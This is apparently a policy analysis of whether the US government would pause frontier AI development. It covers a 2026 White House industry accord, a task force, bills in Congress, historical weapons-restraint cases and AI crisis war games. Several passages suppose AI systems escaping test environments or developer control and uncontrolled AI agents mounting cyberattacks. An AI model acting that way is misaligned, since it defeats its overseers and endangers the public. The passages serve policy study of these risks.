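Trump answered the September appeals by refusing to put "brakes" on AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his term for AI in general). The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and to prevent them from hacking or accessing systems they should not reach. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee will check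 these controls.

The accord does not commit any company to slow down or stop. Its monitoring could still help bring about a pause because it covers training, when a company can still decide not to finish a model. An auditor who found that an unfinished model was trying to break out of its test environment would have to tell the board committee. But the directors on that committee would face the same pressure from competitors and investors as the managers, and the accord does not require the directors to tell the government.

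The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings might be the closest they have to a forum for discussing a joint slowdown, but the companies have no antitrust waiver, and Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns. The signatories say only that it may make sense "over time" to turn their promises into law, and Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

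### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to the Hindustan Times.

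Some of these people have taken positions that matter for a pause. Ferguson had been suspicious of calls for an antitrust exemption, the main help the companies wanted. Hegseth wrote in January that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Michael oversees the Pentagon's board for removing delays. Nobody on the reported list is known mainly for work on the dangers of advanced AI.

According to press reports, the group's charter extends beyond military advantage to biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water supplies. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards.

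That duty would help with a pause. Companies now decide how much to disclose, so a dangerous event inside a laboratory may go unreported. Under a reporting law, officials would hear about an accident like the Hugging Face attack while they could still respond, though they might choose to protect networks and let training continue.

The report to Trump is due in February 2027 and must also cover standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Clayton expects rules to emerge through dialogue, and has pointed to the ways the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve manage risk. The Federal Reserve can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, but Clayton has not said that he wants similar powers over AI companies.

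House Democrats Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer doubted that a task force would be adequate. Trahan said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. The president created the task force without Congress, and he or a successor could end it the same way.

### Talking to Beijing

In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down. The channel still matters for a pause, because each side could use it to explain an accident that the other might mistake for an attack. Either side could also use it to warn that an AI system has escaped its developer's control, which could persuade the other that the danger is real.

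An agreement to stop training would need much more than a channel for messages, including reliable ways to check compliance. But officials who had spent a year exchanging incident reports would be better placed to start work on one than officials who had never spoken. For now, the existing agreement gives American leaders no reason to expect that China would stop training if the United States did.

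### Congress

Members of Congress have gone further than the administration, but mostly in bills and speeches. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems (AI far beyond human ability), create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI, and pause advanced AI development until the government had safety regulations in place.

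The length of this pause would depend on how quickly officials wrote the rules. Major federal regulations often take more than a year, and the middle estimate of the American lead is 6.5 months, so the pause could easily outlast the lead unless China stopped too. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian wants the United States to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate with China to make the halt international.

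The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in the autumn, is much closer to the accord. It would require risk management, stronger corporate governance and outside evaluation. It might get more support than a ban because many companies have already promised these measures. It would regulate how companies develop AI but would not necessarily slow them down.

Calls for action grew in late November, after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari said Congress could not wait until 2027 and should pause advanced AI development. After that month's elections, Sanders asked "the new Democratic majority" to do the same. A bill to impose a pause would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

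As Fithian pointed out, Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to. Company leaders that year typically described the danger in stark terms without saying who should stop them. Even the deadlines that the accord's signatories accepted in December did not require any of them to slow down.

### Blocked, irrelevant or preparing

Officials refused to help with a coordinated pause, but nobody has shown that their refusal prevented one. They did not interfere when OpenAI and Anthropic paused. Trump and Bessent rejected a national pause, and the companies did not get the antitrust waiver they had asked for. But some antitrust experts thought they did not need a waiver, and with investors watching, the companies might not have slowed down together even with one.

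The view that the government was irrelevant fits the training pauses best. The managers decided when to stop and resume, and the accord mostly asks companies to do things many already did in some form. That view fits the Fable case badly, because the government took a leading model away from all its users within a day. So far, the government has had a large influence on who can use frontier models and almost none on how fast companies build them.

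A stronger argument is that officials have begun to build some of what a pause would need. The NSA can judge which models are dangerous, at least for hacking. Officials see some models before release, auditors will examine the companies' controls during training, Michael is working on a system for reporting incidents, and there is a channel to Beijing. If the government wanted to pause in 2027, it would know more about what it was stopping than it would have in early 2026.

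However, a government that only wanted to win the AI race would build most of the same things. It would want to know which models are best at hacking, keep them from China and hear about breaches quickly. Officials have not asked Congress for the authority to halt a training run, the one power that only makes sense if they might want to slow down. If the February report recommends it, the case that they might want to will be much stronger.

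Trump has talked about leadership and self-policing, but the NSA reportedly asked for the controls that became the year's most restrictive government action. The administration at first let Anthropic release Fable, on 9 June, and imposed the controls only after Jassy's warning had reached Bessent. With more authority, the NSA might have kept Fable off the market from the start, but there is no report that the NSA asked any company to stop training.

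## What security establishments did when restraint was possible

Between 1944 and 1972, American presidents and their advisers faced choices about nuclear and biological weapons much like the choice of whether to pause AI. Most of the American records are now public. The government kept going in two well-known cases and stopped in three.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

The United States started building the atomic bomb because scientists feared that Germany would have one first. In November 1944 an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found a German physicist's papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany had given up any serious attempt in 1942.

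Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, had joined the project only to deter Hitler. In an article published 40 years later and extracted in *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that once it was clear the Germans had abandoned their own project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

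Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, and he asked some of them why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared that leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most of the staff had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

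Los Alamos also made it hard for a doubter to persuade anyone. When Rotblat asked to leave, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the accusations were false, but the intelligence chief still forbade him to tell anyone his reason for leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. This is an example of what critics of a secret AGI project fear, since the one person who acted on the new intelligence could not discuss it with the others.

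Rotblat also remembered General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Barton Bernstein has questioned Rotblat's memory, and another writer has suggested that Groves was testing Rotblat's loyalty. If Rotblat was right, Groves already saw the Soviet Union as a rival while the United States was still at war with Germany.

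No senior official is known to have proposed stopping the Manhattan Project on the grounds that Germany had no bomb. The United States was still fighting Japan, and as early as 1943 military planners had discussed using the bomb on a Japanese fleet. But Japan could not build a bomb, so there was no longer a race. CERN Courier notes that this was common knowledge at Los Alamos, and that few of the staff questioned whether to continue. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, testified in 1954 that his staff never worked harder than after Germany surrendered.

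The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union, before the bomb was ready, about controlling atomic weapons. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed instead to keep the project secret and to have Bohr investigated in case he was leaking information. Soviet spies were already passing on secrets from it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

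In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission chose the Manhattan Project as its model for an AGI program. The project is strong evidence against the idea that a government will slow down once it has a safe lead. In early 1945 the United States was more than four years ahead of every other country in building an atomic bomb, and it did not use any of that lead to pause.

### The hydrogen bomb

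The Soviet test led the American government to consider building a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The decision to build it is the closest historical case to a decision inside a national AI project. The government owned the whole program, its experts advised restraint, and the president overruled them.

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, asked its scientific advisers about building the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present at the meeting, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash program, although they thought the bomb could probably be built within five years (General Advisory Committee, 30 October 1949). Six of them said that the United States should never produce it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted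 the president to invite other countries to promise not to develop it. A ninth member, Glenn Seaborg, was abroad and had written that he could not bring himself to oppose the bomb.

The advisers argued that if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway, the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs. It had well over 100, while the Soviet Union had at most a few. Fermi and Rabi added that a promise not to build the hydrogen bomb could work without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* recounts that the American military had just detected fallout from the first Soviet atomic test. The committee also wanted the country to make more atomic bombs, which would give the armed forces a substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

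The Atomic Energy Commission's members split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. In a memorandum printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they told Truman that the question could not "be finally resolved within the Commission". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that the United States could not accept the Soviets having a weapon it lacked. Leading members of Congress and physicists such as Edward Teller also lobbied for the bomb.

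Truman then asked his secretaries of state and defence and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, for a recommendation on the hydrogen bomb. When he met them for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, nobody had asked Stalin whether he would agree to a ban. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and said that in that case the United States had no choice.

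Stalin would probably have refused an agreement not to build the hydrogen bomb, or agreed and cheated. Soviet physicists had been working on the bomb since 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of them, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller bomb that used some of the same reactions nine months later, and a full hydrogen bomb in 1955.

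This makes Truman's decision look sensible, but he might have had time to wait. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the American weapons laboratories, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the overruled advisers had been basically right. He argued that the United States could have watched for a Soviet test and then built its own hydrogen bomb, relying on its much larger stock of atomic bombs in the meantime. But York was writing with hindsight that Truman lacked. Truman's advisers overestimated some of the dangers of waiting because they could not see into the Soviet program.

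The case gives reason to doubt that a safety board can restrain a national project. This board was independent and distinguished, and the members present were unanimous, but it could only advise. Under the rule that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for an AGI project, its opposition would have blocked the work unless the president or Congress changed the rule. But the president and the leading members of Congress wanted the weapon.

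### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Eisenhower was willing to stop nuclear testing, which his weapons laboratories valued highly. In May 1954, the General Advisory Committee (1954) had called tests one of the most important parts of the weapons program. But radioactive fallout from an American test that year fell on a Japanese fishing boat and on people living in the Marshall Islands, and by 1958 the public around the world was pressing strongly for an end to testing.

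The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958, just after finishing one series and before the United States began its own. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring posts could detect most explosions above five kilotons, about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Eisenhower then offered to suspend US tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did the same and the two sides negotiated a treaty.

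Eisenhower's science advisers supported his effort to halt nuclear testing, partly because the United States had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union and a halt would preserve its advantage. Most of the officials responsible for nuclear weapons opposed a halt. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Joint Chiefs argued that the weapons laboratories would fall behind and that the Soviets could cheat with small underground tests. The argument about cheating grew stronger after American scientists found from underground tests that small explosions were harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought.

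The United States and the Soviet Union rushed to finish as many nuclear tests as they could before a testing moratorium was due to begin at the end of October 1958, and the Soviet Union held two more in the first days of November. Neither side then tested for almost three years, although nobody had signed an agreement. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume but would give notice first. The American weapons laboratories kept their staff and ran tiny experiments that released almost no nuclear energy.

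Khrushchev ended the moratorium on nuclear testing during a crisis over Berlin. He told his scientists in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn, and when Sakharov passed him a note objecting, Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and exploded a bomb a day or so later. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States conducted a small underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet one but did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962.

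A rival that prepares during a pause can move faster after it than before. In the formula for the length of a pause, the rival's speed, r, was close to zero for nearly three years and then far above one. Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. In 1963, however, he signed a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, where they were hardest to detect. Each side could check for tests elsewhere with its own instruments.

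Eisenhower agreed to a moratorium on nuclear tests against the advice of much of his security establishment. It lasted 34 months, and the United States still had the stronger nuclear force when testing resumed. Advocates of an AI pause would welcome that result, but the moratorium slowed only one part of the arms race, because the American and Soviet governments kept building missiles and bombs throughout.

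### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon gave up the biological weapons that the United States had been making since the Second World War. His own defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review that spring, when the public was angry about the use of chemicals in Vietnam and an accident that had killed thousands of sheep near an army test site in Utah.

The Nixon administration's 1969 review of the American biological weapons programme took about six months. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to make the weapons, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and most of the civilian officials thought they were of little use. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that germ weapons were cheap and that American work on them would teach poorer countries how to build something as deadly as a nuclear bomb. Nixon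 ordered the army to destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without asking the Soviet Union to do anything in return.

Field trials in the Pacific during the 1960s suggested that germs spread from aircraft could infect people over very large areas. But biological weapons had little military value for the United States because it already had nuclear weapons, which worked faster and more predictably. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that he would answer a germ attack on the United States with nuclear weapons.

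The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, along with dozens of other countries. It bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspection system. Soviet leaders soon began secretly expanding their own program on a huge scale, hiding much of it inside a civilian organization called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a senior manager who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a fraud.

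In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Western officials suspected the truth, but they learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons program only after a scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the program in 1992.

The United States gave up biological weapons without verification, and the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years. The cheating did little visible damage to American security because nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. This case is poor support for an AI pause without checks on China, because officials who think AGI will decide the balance of power would not expect anything else to make up for losing the race to build it.

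### The missile defence treaty

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both developing interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, came to think that a large system would waste money, because the Soviet Union could cheaply overwhelm it by building more missiles. Such a system could also make war more likely if one side thought it could strike first and then stop the other's weakened retaliation.

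At a meeting in 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and President Johnson urged the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defenses. Kosygin could not see what was wrong with defending people, and the Soviet Union was already building a system around Moscow. The Joint Chiefs wanted an American system, and later that year the administration announced a limited one, partly because of pressure from Congress.

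Nixon proposed a different system in 1969, and the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. He and Kissinger used the program as a bargaining chip in arms talks that began that November. By then Soviet leaders had come to accept limits on missile defence, perhaps because they feared American technology would win a race to build it. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each, which they reduced to one site in 1974.

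Each country could check the other's compliance with satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A national defence would need large radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation. The limits otherwise held until the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, after 30 years.

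The Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty partly because the administration promised them new submarines and bombers. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries put many more warheads on their missiles over the next decade.

### What made stopping acceptable

The table compares the American government's situation in each case as its officials saw it at the time.

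| Decision | Expected military value | Lead over the rival | Ability to check | Rival's agreement | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb, 1944–45 | Very high | Years | None | Not sought | Continued |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Very high | Unknown, with a large lead in atomic bombs | Large tests only | Not sought | Continued |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | High for new designs | Substantial | Good for large tests, poor for small underground ones | Informal | Stopped for 34 months |
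| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a nuclear power | Unknown | None | Not required | Stopped, while the rival cheated |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Doubtful | Probably some | Good | Treaty | Limited for 30 years |

Low military value explains restraint better than any other factor. Officials built both weapons that they expected to change the balance of power, and they fully gave up only the one they thought they could do without. A lead helped Eisenhower's case, but a much longer lead made no difference in 1945. Verification helped the missile treaty last, but Nixon gave up biological weapons with no means of verification.

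In all three cases of stopping, the main competition continued. The United States kept its nuclear forces when it gave up biological weapons, kept building bombs during the nuclear test moratorium, and added warheads after limiting missile defences. The officials who agreed to stop could still believe the country was safe. A pause in frontier AI would stop the competition that officials now care about most, so it looks more like the hydrogen bomb, which the United States went ahead and built, than like any of these three.

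Security officials did not always take the same side. Laird started the review of biological weapons, and McNamara argued against missile defences when few others in power did. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep their options open in all the later cases, though they accepted the missile treaty in return for other weapons. The president always made the final choice, and both Eisenhower and Nixon were willing to overrule opponents or win them over with concessions. A prediction of whether a national project would pause should therefore consider who the president is and what he expects the technology to do, as well as what the Pentagon usually wants.

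Five cases are too few to support a rule, and historians remember them partly because somebody important argued for restraint. The armed forces have dropped many other weapons projects without debate, usually because the projects cost too much or did not work.

### What players do in war games

War games offer another kind of evidence, since players can face an AI crisis that has not happened yet. The most extensive published account covers *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop game in which players act as government leaders and company executives while AI improves. In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues described what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

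Races between the teams tended to destabilize the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on cooperation between countries. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep. Theft of AI systems mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) presented the results as support for the fear that runaway competition would drive people to adopt unsafe technology.

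These findings come from the organizers' experience. They don't include how often a player acting as president paused when the company executives would not have, which we would need to know to compare governments with companies.

The research organization RAND has run a separate series called *Infinite Potential*, in which players act as members of the National Security Council and advise the president. In one scenario, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached AGI and asks the government for help. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarize six games:

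- Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's.
- Players who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in order to reach an understanding with China.
- Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures.

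The players had the same job and the same information, so their differences came from their beliefs. This is consistent with Katzke and Futerman's reasoning about officials who compare a Chinese victory with a loss of control. The third group is especially relevant to a pause because the normal procedures they wanted to bypass would include any review that might slow the work.

In another RAND scenario, China has an AI system that repairs software flaws so fast that American spies are losing their access to Chinese networks. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, many players wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. They could not be sure China was behind the cyberattacks that followed. The players, some of them former senior security officials, were more willing to take risks because they feared a permanent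 shift in power.

In a third scenario, the enemy is an AI system. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four games that begin with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week into the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. In the first days of a real accident, officials might therefore mistake a warning about AI for an attack by a rival, and speed up AI development when they should stop it.

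#### How much the games can prove

Smith and colleagues ran each game in two hours with 10 to 16 players, who needed no preparation and did not have to imitate any real official. They say they would need many more games before judging which policies work best. Girven, also of RAND, counted 52 games across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play, and describes the aim as preparedness rather than prediction.

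The organizers of these games also decide much of the result when they write the scenario. Players who begin with an intelligence report that China is racing are likely to discuss how to race. According to one participant, the players' instructions decided even more of the result in two versions of a game from the AI Futures Project. In the first, the American leadership was unusually competent and worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese leadership had those qualities and the American leadership did not. The AI systems won easily, partly because China had less influence over the other players. The contrast suggests an American government willing to pause matters more than a Chinese one, but it can't show how likely either is.

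Small games also simplify the institutions that would push for a pause. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game for about a dozen people in which one man played the entire AI safety field. No player loses an election, a budget or a war by stopping. The games are better evidence of which arguments officials would hear than of how many officials those arguments would persuade.

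### How far the cases carry over to AI

In all five historical cases, the government owned or paid for the technology, so the president could stop it with an order to his own agencies. Private companies build frontier AI, and no law clearly lets the president order them to stop training. The history is therefore better evidence of how a national project would behave than of what would happen under the present arrangement. Companies can also stop without asking the government, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, whereas the scientists at Los Alamos could only resign.

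AI progress is also much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Nuclear explosions shake the ground and leave fallout, and satellites can photograph missile silos and radars. A data centre reveals much less, and a company can improve its training methods without building anything. The biological weapons ban is the closer comparison, because a laboratory working on vaccines can look much like one working on weapons, and the Soviet Union used this similarity to hide its program for years.

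The speed of AI leaves less time for the kind of deliberation that led to restraint. Truman took three months to decide about the hydrogen bomb after his advisers reported, which would use almost half of a 6.5-month lead. Nixon's review of biological weapons took about six months, nearly the whole lead. The talks that produced the missile treaty lasted two and a half years. If officials waited for a warning before starting such deliberations or negotiations, China could catch up before they finished.

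Some differences between AI and earlier weapons favour a pause. Soviet leaders benefited from cheating because biological weapons gave them something they wanted. A country that cheats on an AI pause might build a system it can't control, so its leaders would have a reason to keep the agreement if they believed in the danger. Some of the scientists working on the atomic bomb briefly had a similar fear, that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that it could not. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

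Scholars also draw opposite conclusions from the nuclear age. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Nuclear history gives this some support, since the test moratorium came after the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and the missile treaty came after the Soviet Union had built about as many missiles as the United States. But the two countries could negotiate after the race because nobody had used the new weapons. If the first superintelligence escaped human control, there would be no later chance to agree on limits.

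Trump's view of the rival has so far resembled Truman's. When a reporter asked him in September 2026 whether he worried that AI could cause human extinction, he said no, and that his concern was what would happen "if we don't win AI", as Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. He also said that the United States was ahead of China "by a pretty good period". Eisenhower's advisers had treated a lead as a reason the country could stop.
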